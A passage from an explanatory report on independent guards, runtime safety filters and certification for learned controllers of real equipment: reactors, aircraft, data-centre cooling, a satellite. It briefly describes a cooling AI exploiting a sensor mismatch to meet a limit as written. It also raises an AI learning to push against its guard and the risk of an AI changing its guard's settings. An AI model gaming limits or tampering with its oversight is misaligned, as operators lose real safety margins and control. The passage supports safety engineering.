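|---|---|---|
| 180 °C | 20 °C | 2 °C per second |
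| 190 °C | 10 °C | 1 °C per second |
| 195 °C | 5 °C | 0.5 °C per second |
| 199 °C | 1 °C | 0.1 °C per second |
| 200 °C | 0 °C | None |

Even if the AI always heated the vessel as fast as the condition allowed, the margin would fall from 20 °C to about 7.4 °C after ten seconds and 1 °C after thirty, and would never reach zero. A larger α lets the AI approach the limit faster but requires a sharper correction near it.

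Suppose the vessel is at 190 °C, where the condition allows it to heat by at most 1 °C per second. The AI asks for a valve opening of 20%, which would let the vessel heat by 1.5 °C per second. If an opening of 30% would reduce this to 1 °C per second, the filter sends 30%, because it changes the AI's command only as much as the condition requires.

The guarantee holds only if the filter can always find a command that meets the condition. In the table, that means the valve must be able to change the heating rate immediately, but real cooling takes time to work. Engineers can allow for this by applying the condition to the temperature the vessel will reach by the time the cooling takes effect.

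### The reactor's time budget

Suppose the vessel can heat by at most 2 °C per second, the guard needs 1 second to detect the danger, and cooling takes effect 4 seconds later. The vessel can then heat by 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 °C before the cooling works. To keep the vessel within 200 °C, the guard must be set to trip at 190 °C or lower.

For any reaction time, the latest safe starting temperature is

200 − 2 × (reaction time + 4)

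| Who responds | Reaction time | Latest safe starting temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic guard | 1 second | 190 °C |
| A very quick person | 6 seconds | 180 °C |
| An operator who has to notice and act | 30 seconds | 132 °C |

To stop the fastest heating in time, the operator would have to start responding at 132 °C, which is 48 °C below the normal operating temperature of 180 °C. A person therefore can't be the last guard against heating that fast.

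The same calculation applies to the independent trip, which acts at 195 °C. If the trip also has a 5-second delay, it keeps the vessel below 200 °C only when heating is no faster than 1 °C per second. At 2 °C per second, the vessel would reach 205 °C. The plant would have to lower the trip's threshold to 190 °C or halve its delay, and then set the guard to act slightly before the trip so that the trip stays in reserve.

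People can still handle slower problems, such as a gradual loss of cooling as scale builds up. Under the rule in the Purdue slides, an operator counts as a layer of protection only if they have about 20 minutes to respond. Starting from 180 °C, that means the temperature can rise by no more than about 1 °C per minute, whereas in the worst case it rises 120 times faster.

### How quickly do people take over?

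Most measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Each study measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a critical event. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

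| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| An alert with sound instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster, from only a few studies |

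Safety depends on the slowest responses, so these results don't establish that a human guard would be fast enough, even though an average driver would meet the reactor's 6-second allowance. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals can take much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. They also note that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

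Even the drivers with the longest times may have been able to take over sooner. They averaged almost 20 seconds, but they had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry. Reviews also differ on how much alerts help. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, finds that alerts shorten takeover time by 64.7%, a much larger effect than the 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report.

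A plant operator has a harder job than most of these drivers, because the operator has to notice an alarm, work out whether the sensor or the vessel is at fault, and find the right command. The calculation assumes this takes 30 seconds, but anything over 6 seconds is too slow. Boeing allowed 737 MAX pilots three seconds, which was close to the drivers' average, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

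### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the best evidence that an automatic guard can take over in time. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the Air Force began using it in late 2014.

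Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 version uses only this manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots can easily understand it.

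In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called over the radio, but the student was unconscious and couldn't respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

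Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated and come from organisations that developed the system. They already exceed an early projection, reported by DefenceTalk, that it would save ten lives over the rest of the F-16's service. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but the counts can't confirm that figure because they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent.

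Unnecessary activations, which engineers call nuisance activations, were a central concern for the designers. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because a guard can't protect pilots who switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

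To find out what pilots would accept, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers of Auto GCAS decided that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which recovery was possible. This design target does not show how often the system has interrupted pilots in service.

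The same compromise applies to the reactor's guard. Having it act at 185 °C instead of 190 °C leaves more room for error but may ruin more good batches, and operators may start looking for ways to bypass the guard.

In Auto GCAS, the unverified controller is a human pilot, but the same kind of guard could in principle protect an aircraft such as the X-62A, a test aircraft that learned controllers have flown. F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, which helped them trust it, but an AI should not be able to turn off its guard.

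### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Only 11 machines were in use, according to Feitelson's slides of the same title on the paper.

The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which required a much stronger beam. Feitelson's slides trace the accidents to errors in how the software handled the timing of the operator's input. These errors alone need not have harmed anyone, but Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that the design relied entirely on the computer for safety. It had no hardware interlocks, which are physical devices or circuits that prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state.

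*The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that an older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that caused the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The error was deadly in the Therac-25, which had no separate guard. The machines differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is still strong evidence for keeping such a guard.

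Leveson and Turner report that the remedies after the accidents included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Like the reactor's trip, the circuit works without identifying the cause.

Designers have not fully learned this lesson. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a review 30 years later, that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such software can still be a good guard if it is simple, verified and separate from the main program.

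A guard can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistaken or missing requirements rather than coding errors like those in the Therac-25. If nobody has realised that the reactor is dangerous above 185 °C at a high feed rate, even a perfectly built guard set to 190 °C will act too late.

### What can defeat the guard?

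The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection is lost if an operating-system fault crashes the simple controller or the monitor. Sharing a temperature sensor with the AI is as dangerous for the guard as for the trip.

The guard needs its own sensor, processor and power supply. It also needs checks that it is working, such as a regular signal that shows it is still running and a test that each reading is plausible. The right response to a failed check depends on the machine. Auto GCAS does not intervene if one of its supporting systems has failed, because a wrong manoeuvre could fly a working aircraft into the ground. At the reactor, a failed guard should usually stop the feed and start the cooling, because an unnecessary shutdown does far less harm than an explosion.

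Separate hardware doesn't help if the AI can change the guard's settings, so engineers should protect those settings with a physical key switch, as they do the controllers' programs. Staff should also log every time the guard intervenes. Frequent interventions may mean the AI is getting worse, or that it has learned to push towards the limit and rely on the guard to correct it.

The guard's guarantee also fails if the guard's model of the process is wrong. If the vessel can heat by 3 °C per second instead of 2, a guard that acts at 190 °C lets it reach 205 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

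Designers usually respond by planning for a range of possible behaviour rather than a single prediction, but a wider range leaves less room for normal operation. If the temperature rises by 3 °C per second and cooling takes 6 seconds instead of 4, the guard would have to act at 200 − 3 × (1 + 6) = 179 °C, below the normal operating temperature. The plant would then need faster cooling or a slower reaction. Regular tests of the cooling system would keep the range narrower, because engineers could measure the delay instead of assuming the worst case.

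A better estimate doesn't help if the backup action fails. At T2 Laboratories, where the cooling had probably failed, a command for more cooling water from the same system might have done nothing. The guard should also be able to stop the feed and use a separate water line.

### When the system can't simply stop

The reactor has a fairly clear safe state, with the feed off and the vessel cool, although reaching it can leave the second reactor short of water. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe paths that a vehicle can safely repeat instead of stopping, such as a circle in clear airspace for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The guard then has to check both that the vehicle is safe now and that it can still reach that path.

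For some machines, engineers may be unable to prove in advance that any backup controller will always work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. The backup controller proposes a plan for keeping the system safe, and the system follows a new plan only if it passes the checks. If a plan fails, the system can fall back on the last one that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this method prevented collisions even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft fly.

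Two dangers can also require opposite responses. An aircraft might need to climb to avoid the ground and descend to avoid another aircraft. A guard that deals with the most urgent danger first is easier to build but may break another limit. One that accounts for both at once can find a better manoeuvre but takes much more money and time to develop.

An aircraft can stay in a holding pattern only until it runs low on fuel, but that may give a person who would be too slow to prevent the collision several minutes to decide where the aircraft should land.

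## Where have learned controllers run real equipment, and with what limits?

Several organisations have let learned controllers run real equipment within limits similar to those Auto GCAS places on a human pilot. The records of these deployments are the best available evidence that operators can safely give an AI write access, but most come from the developers themselves, and only some of the equipment could have killed anyone.

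### Cooling data centres and other buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so the companies let the AI apply them itself. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The AI discarded actions that broke the operators' limits or had low-confidence predictions, and sent the best of the rest to the data centre.

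A local control system then checked each command against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control switched automatically to conventional rules, and operators could also make the switch at any time. The companies also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the savings.

Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. These are company figures without a controlled comparison. Gamble and Gao do not report how often control reverted to the conventional rules.

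*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might have been ordinary predictive control. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes its algorithm as similar to the data-centre one. The classification matters little for safety, because neural networks chose commands for real equipment in either case.

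Luo and colleagues tested their controller on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It could change 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Its commands had to stay within 59 limits, and software could check this before sending them. Another 24 limits applied to the results, such as the temperature of the water supply. The controller could only predict whether a command would break one of these 24, so nobody could guarantee that they would be met.

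Each test lasted three months, with the AI and the conventional rules controlling the equipment on alternate days. Adjusted for weather and demand, energy use was 9% lower under the AI at the university and 13% lower at the other site. The savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was near capacity and the AI had fewer choices.

Good limits were also hard to write in the trials. The managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list every such situation in advance. Some limits conflicted and ruled out every command, so the AI had to hand control back to the conventional rules.

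In one case, the AI learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, but the sensors inside the chillers (the refrigeration machines) read 2 °F higher than the one on the supply pipe. The AI could set a chiller to 47 °F and the supply sensor would still read 45 °F. This saved energy and obeyed the limit as written. But if the supply sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been at 47 °F. Relying on a sensor mismatch in this way could be dangerous at the reactor, although slightly warm water is only a minor problem in an office.

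The controller also retrained every day and deliberately tried a promising but uncertain command about 5% of the time. That is reasonable for a cooling system, but in a plant where one bad command could start a runaway reaction, engineers would probably want the controller to experiment in a simulator.

### A chemical plant and a gas plant

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR gave an AI more direct access. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI set the valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days in January and February 2022. Experienced operators had previously set these valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't cope with sudden changes in the weather. The AI had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

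The companies trained the controller in a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then compared its commands with live data and with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied. They connected the controller to the valves only after these checks. The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction.

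Over the 840 hours, the column made saleable product with essentially no human intervention. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total, according to Yokogawa (2023). Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the same AI model kept working after engineers modified the plant. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control, and the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system.

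This is the most relevant case for the cooled reactor, because the AI moved real valves in a chemical plant for months. But all the evidence comes from announcements by the seller and its customer, who report no problems. They don't say whether an interlock ever blocked a command, or whether anyone tested the AI on the real column with a failed sensor or a stuck valve.

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI controllers together run the unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the companies trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025)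 reports that the plant has since used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced the installation.

### Plasma in a fusion experiment

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues published an experiment in which a neural network controlled the magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller calculates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then corrects it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the network turned the raw measurements directly into commands, without first calculating the shape.

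Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to step in. The main limit on the AI's authority was how briefly it was in control, since a plasma in the TCV tokamak typically lasts only a second or two. Losing control usually ruins the experiment and can strain the machine, but it doesn't endanger the public.

The early network had weaknesses that matter for other equipment. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), by a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, lists lower accuracy than conventional control, an error that persists after the plasma settles, and long training for each new task. The team reduced these problems and confirmed the improvements on TCV.

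*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports that a different neural-network method also produced precise plasma shapes on TCV. But the demonstrations of one network adapting in real time to many different shapes were done in simulation. Learned control of TCV was still a research project four years after the first experiment, and routine use was left to future work.

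### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, on 12 flights over 16 days, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). Their opponents on those flights were simulated. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues, but found that the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations.

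In September 2023, the AI flew against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Aerospace America reports that the two safety pilots on each flight never had to take over. The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the AI won.

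The safety pilots could not have protected against every error. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft would have closed the last 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds, while drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.7 seconds on average. A pilot could more easily have corrected a slow error, such as drifting towards the edge of the permitted airspace.

These flights are also hard to treat as the record of a single controller. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, often overnight, and sometimes uploaded changes while the aircraft was in the air. DARPA switched between agents from different companies. The flights are good evidence that the team could change an AI quickly without losing an aircraft, but much weaker evidence that any one version was reliable.

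DefenseScoop reports that the programme later carried out 27 autonomous interceptions on eight flights, in which the AI used live data from an infrared sensor. A safety pilot is always aboard when the X-62A flies autonomously, according to FlightGlobal.

### A satellite in orbit

The best-documented case is InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German research satellite that turns by spinning three internal wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first AI to control a satellite's orientation in orbit. A small neural network set each wheel's acceleration once a second, and its weights did not change in flight.

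The team surrounded the AI with a "Safety Cage", software that limited the speed and acceleration of the wheels and monitored how fast the satellite was turning. If the satellite exceeded 20 degrees per second about any axis, the cage would shut the AI off and stop sending commands to the wheels. The satellite could then tumble safely, because it has solar panels on all its long sides. Tests without live supervision could last at most 15 minutes.

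| | Physical maximum | Limit during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 16,400 rpm | 1,500 rpm on two wheels, 700 on the third |
| Wheel acceleration | 336 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |

The speed limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the sensor that measures the satellite's rotation. A wheel can turn the satellite at most at

satellite's rate = wheel speed × wheel's inertia / satellite's inertia

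if both start at rest. With the published inertias, wheels at their speed limits would turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second about two axes and 24 about the third. Even if the rotation sensor were stuck at zero, the satellite couldn't spin much faster than the 20 degrees per second that the team considered safe. The cage does have a weakness, though. It runs as part of the same control software as the AI and uses the same sensor data, so it is less independent than the reactor's trip.

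In December 2025, the AI performed the same turn seven times and settled within 1 degree of the target on every axis each time. The satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven turns. The comparison favours the AI because engineers had designed the conventional controller for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, and Djebko and colleagues don't present it as a contest.

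The AI also coped with faults that its simulator had not included. Wheels sometimes failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and their speed sensors occasionally jumped by more than 150 rpm. But over the seven turns, the AI took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation.

No test triggered the cage, which is a good sign for the AI but means the flights did not show whether the cage would work. The team has not yet tested the AI on the longer task of using magnets to slow wheels that have built up too much speed. Because the satellite has no precise way to measure its absolute orientation, the results show only how accurately it turned relative to its starting position.

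### What the cases have in common

| Case | Level of access | Kind of learned system | Protection outside the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings within limits | Neural networks that improved with new data | Local check of commands, conventional rules, operator override |
| Two commercial sites | Set points and equipment choices within limits | Neural networks retrained daily | Building's own safety checks, conventional rules, operator's switch |
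| JSR distillation column | Actuators (valves) | Reinforcement-learning controller trained in a simulator | Existing interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| Fadhili gas plant | Direct control of one process unit | Several reinforcement-learning controllers trained in a simulator | Plant's existing safety functions |
| TCV tokamak | Actuators (magnetic coils) | Neural networks trained before the experiment | Very short experiments |
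| X-62A | Flying the aircraft | Several AI agents, replaced often | Safety pilots |
| InnoCube satellite | Actuators (three wheels) | Small frozen network | Safety Cage, 15-minute limit, safe idle state |

As far as the published descriptions show, no operator let the AI change programs, sensor calibrations or safety settings, changes that require the highest level of access at the reactor. Where the AI's outputs are public, they are a short list of numbers, such as three wheel accelerations or 12 cooling settings, and none of them changes a limit.

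Most of the operators also had a simpler backup, and they extended the AI's authority in stages. Google's system only gave advice at first. JSR's operators reviewed the AI's commands before it could move a valve, and InnoCube's team relaxed the wheel limits after the first flights.

InnoCube's network had frozen weights, and JSR's model stayed in use after the plant changed, but the cooling controllers kept learning from new data. They operated under limits set outside the AI, and a mistake would usually cause discomfort or a higher electricity bill. This is encouraging for cooling systems, but it isn't a good precedent for a controller that keeps learning on a reactor.

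None of these accounts reports an injury or damaged equipment. But companies are more likely to announce a successful trial than a failed one, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that unpublished trials caused none.

There also appears to be no comparable public record of a language model with standing permission to change set points or controller programs in a working plant. Yokogawa calls the controllers at Fadhili "agents", but they are reinforcement-learning controllers for one process and don't work from written instructions. In Booz Allen's laboratory tests, language models did move industrial equipment, but they were attacking the plant rather than running it.

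### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a controller has a constant chance λ of failing dangerously in any hour, and failures are independent. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is

e^(−λn)

The chance of running n hours without a failure falls to 5% when λn, the expected number of failures, is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. A controller that failed once every 280 hours on average would still have a 5% chance of completing JSR's 840-hour trial without a failure.

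| Clean operation | Upper bound on failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (four full InnoCube runs) | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 840 hours (JSR's first trial) | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 1,000 hours | 0.003 | 14 days |
| 1 year | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| 3 billion hours | 0.000000001 | 114,000 years |

The last row is the usual target for airliners, fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that, one machine would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 34 years. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still three million times too high.

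These are upper bounds, not estimates. JSR's controller may be far more reliable than one failure in 12 days, since a controller that fails once in a million hours would almost certainly also have run without failure in a trial this short.

The rule can also be too generous, because it assumes that every hour is an independent test of the same controller. The cooling AI retrained daily, so each day's clean hours came from a slightly different controller. Hours can also be too similar to count as separate tests. If sudden storms were the main danger to the distillation column and the 35 days included ten of them, the useful sample was ten storms. Ten successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% per storm.

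Simulation can supply far more hours. InnoCube's network trained for a billion one-second steps in its final round, or about 32 years of simulated time. But simulated hours are useful only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and InnoCube took about twice as long to settle in orbit as in simulation. Engineers can learn more from an hour of testing with a stuck sensor or a failed pump than from another hour of normal running, though they would have to run the most dangerous of these tests in a simulator too.

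The airliner target also applies to the aircraft's systems as a whole, including their backups, so an AI doesn't have to meet it alone. The reactor shows how much the backups matter. Suppose its AI has run for a year without a dangerous fault, which leaves an upper bound of about three a year. If the alarm, trip and relief valve are independent of the AI and fail as often as in the earlier calculation, the bound on accidents is

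3 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00003 a year

or one in about 33,000 years. But if the same fault also falsifies the readings that the alarm and the trip use, only the relief valve is left, and the bound rises to 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 a year, or one accident every 33 years. To make up for that loss with a longer clean record, the plant would have to run the AI for another 999 years.

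## What authority do regulators and standards allow an AI?

Showing that an AI is safe by running it in a plant would take roughly 1,000 years. Ordinary software poses the same problem, so regulators judge critical programs mainly by how developers specified, built and checked them. Those methods work poorly for a trained network, and regulators are still working out what to use instead.

### Why certification fits a trained network badly

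Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that requires them to trace each line of code in a critical program to a requirement. If the reactor's valve program had to meet this standard, one requirement might be that the valve is at least 60% open at 184 °C. A developer could point to the line that calculates the opening and to the test that checks it. If a line didn't trace to any requirement, the developer would have to justify or remove it.

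*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI by statistics, claims that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a software failure, because Boeing's MCAS software contributed to two crashes while working as designed. Tracing code to its requirements catches departures from them, but it can't catch a bad requirement.

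A network that has learned the valve rule might contain 5,000 weights, none of which corresponds to the requirement about 184 °C. Developers of conventional programs check that their tests run every line of code, because an untested branch can hide a fault. This check doesn't help with a simple network, which performs the same sequence of calculations for every input. One test runs all of its code but reveals almost nothing about its behaviour at other temperatures.

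More tests help only if the network has few possible inputs. If its only input is a temperature between 100 and 250 °C, in steps of 0.1 °C, engineers can try all 1,501 readings in moments. With ten inputs of 100 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes the general point that no finite set of tests can certify a network across a large range of inputs.

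A mathematical proof can show that a neural network has a property for every input in a range, but it covers only the properties someone has specified. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes Reluplex, the first solver of its kind for neural networks. Researchers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

EASA's alternative is called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and put a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data. The training data partly specify what the network should do, as a written requirement would. If the reactor's records contain no temperature above 184 °C, the developers have to collect more data or forbid the network to operate above that temperature.

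### Assurance levels and independent guards

How much evidence developers need depends on how much harm a malfunction could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 |
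| D | Minor: slight inconvenience | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Designers choose the level by analysing the whole aircraft, usually under a companion standard called ARP4754. A mistake in that analysis can leave a dangerous program with too little checking. Boeing, for example, rated MCAS "Major", which normally corresponds to Level C.

An independent guard can lower the level demanded of an AI. Under ARP4754, if a catastrophe requires two independent parts to go wrong, designers may develop one to Level A and the other to as low as Level C, provided that an error in the second part alone would cause no more harm than Level C allows. A simple guard is much easier to develop to Level A than a network is, so designers would assign Level A to the guard.

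The levels describe how carefully a system is developed, not how often it fails, but failure rates can show how much a guard helps. Suppose the target is at most one catastrophe per billion hours, and the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If no single fault can disable both the AI and the guard, the AI can give a dangerous command once per 100,000 hours and still meet the target. By the rule of three, showing that the AI is this reliable takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous command, which 100 machines running continuously could collect in about four months. Without a guard, they would need about 3,400 years.

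Lowering the level doesn't make a network easy to certify. Level C keeps 62 of the 71 objectives, including tracing code to detailed requirements. Developers would therefore need both the guard and an accepted form of learning assurance.

EASA (2026) takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the company has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

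### EASA's proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and leave the details for particular kinds of aviation to a second proposal. EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have.

| Level | What the AI does | A reactor equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorts old temperature records |
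| 1 | Assists a person | Recommends less cooling |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Moves the set point while an operator watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Runs the cooling valve in an unstaffed plant |

The proposal is meant for Levels 1 and 2, so it covers systems that do more than advise. A Level 2 system can act on its own, and its safety depends partly on whether the person overseeing it has time to respond. At the reactor, an operator could oversee an AI that moves the set point by 1 °C per minute, but not one that can cause heating of 2 °C per second. EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable plan for alerts, override and recovery.

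The proposal also limits which techniques developers can use. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns without labels). EASA left reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. One likely reason for deferring reinforcement learning is that a controller trained by trial and error has no fixed set of examples for a regulator to inspect, so learning assurance would have to examine the simulator as well. Yokogawa's controllers on the distillation column and at Fadhili would both fall outside the proposal if they were aviation systems, however well they have performed.

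In comments quoted by Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA adds that it will initially limit how critical an AI's function may be, and that it won't permit an AI to learn while in service in certified environments. Developers can still retrain a model offline and install the new version through a documented change process. This policy would rule out the daily retraining that Google and DeepMind's cooling controllers used, at least without a review of each version.

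In its 2024 concept paper, the basis for the 2025 proposal, EASA observed that high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit facts and rules. Such systems are easier to trace, but the proposal defers them too.

### Has the second proposal appeared?

EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but there was no sign of it by 10 September. During EASA's AI conference that week, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The second proposal is a large job, as EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list more than a dozen sets of rules to amend, including those for airworthiness, drones, pilot licences and air traffic control.

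EASA's technical guidance has moved faster than its rules. In June 2026 it released a draft of its next concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules, and Level 3 systems whose human user may not be present. The draft doesn't authorise anyone to fly a Level 3 system, although EASA can use its concept papers in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

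The first approvals will probably be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots about overrunning the runway as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2, or at Level 3 with a human override, before 2035, and none without an override until 2050. These dates are a rough guide at best, because they are second-hand and hard to reconcile with a proposal that already covers Level 2.

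### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a set of rules. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where a failure would do less harm and using that experience to decide what more critical uses need. It also relies on industry standards, so the FAA and EASA both have an interest in the joint standard that engineers in Europe and America are writing.

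That standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its authors come from EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and SAE, its American counterpart. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on AI hardware, regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way to comply with their future rules.

The draft builds on the V-shaped process common in engineering, in which developers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. It joins two Vs into a W. In one half, developers design and validate the trained model. In the other, they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. For example, if a chip stores the weights with fewer digits, the model might output a valve opening of 57% instead of 60%.

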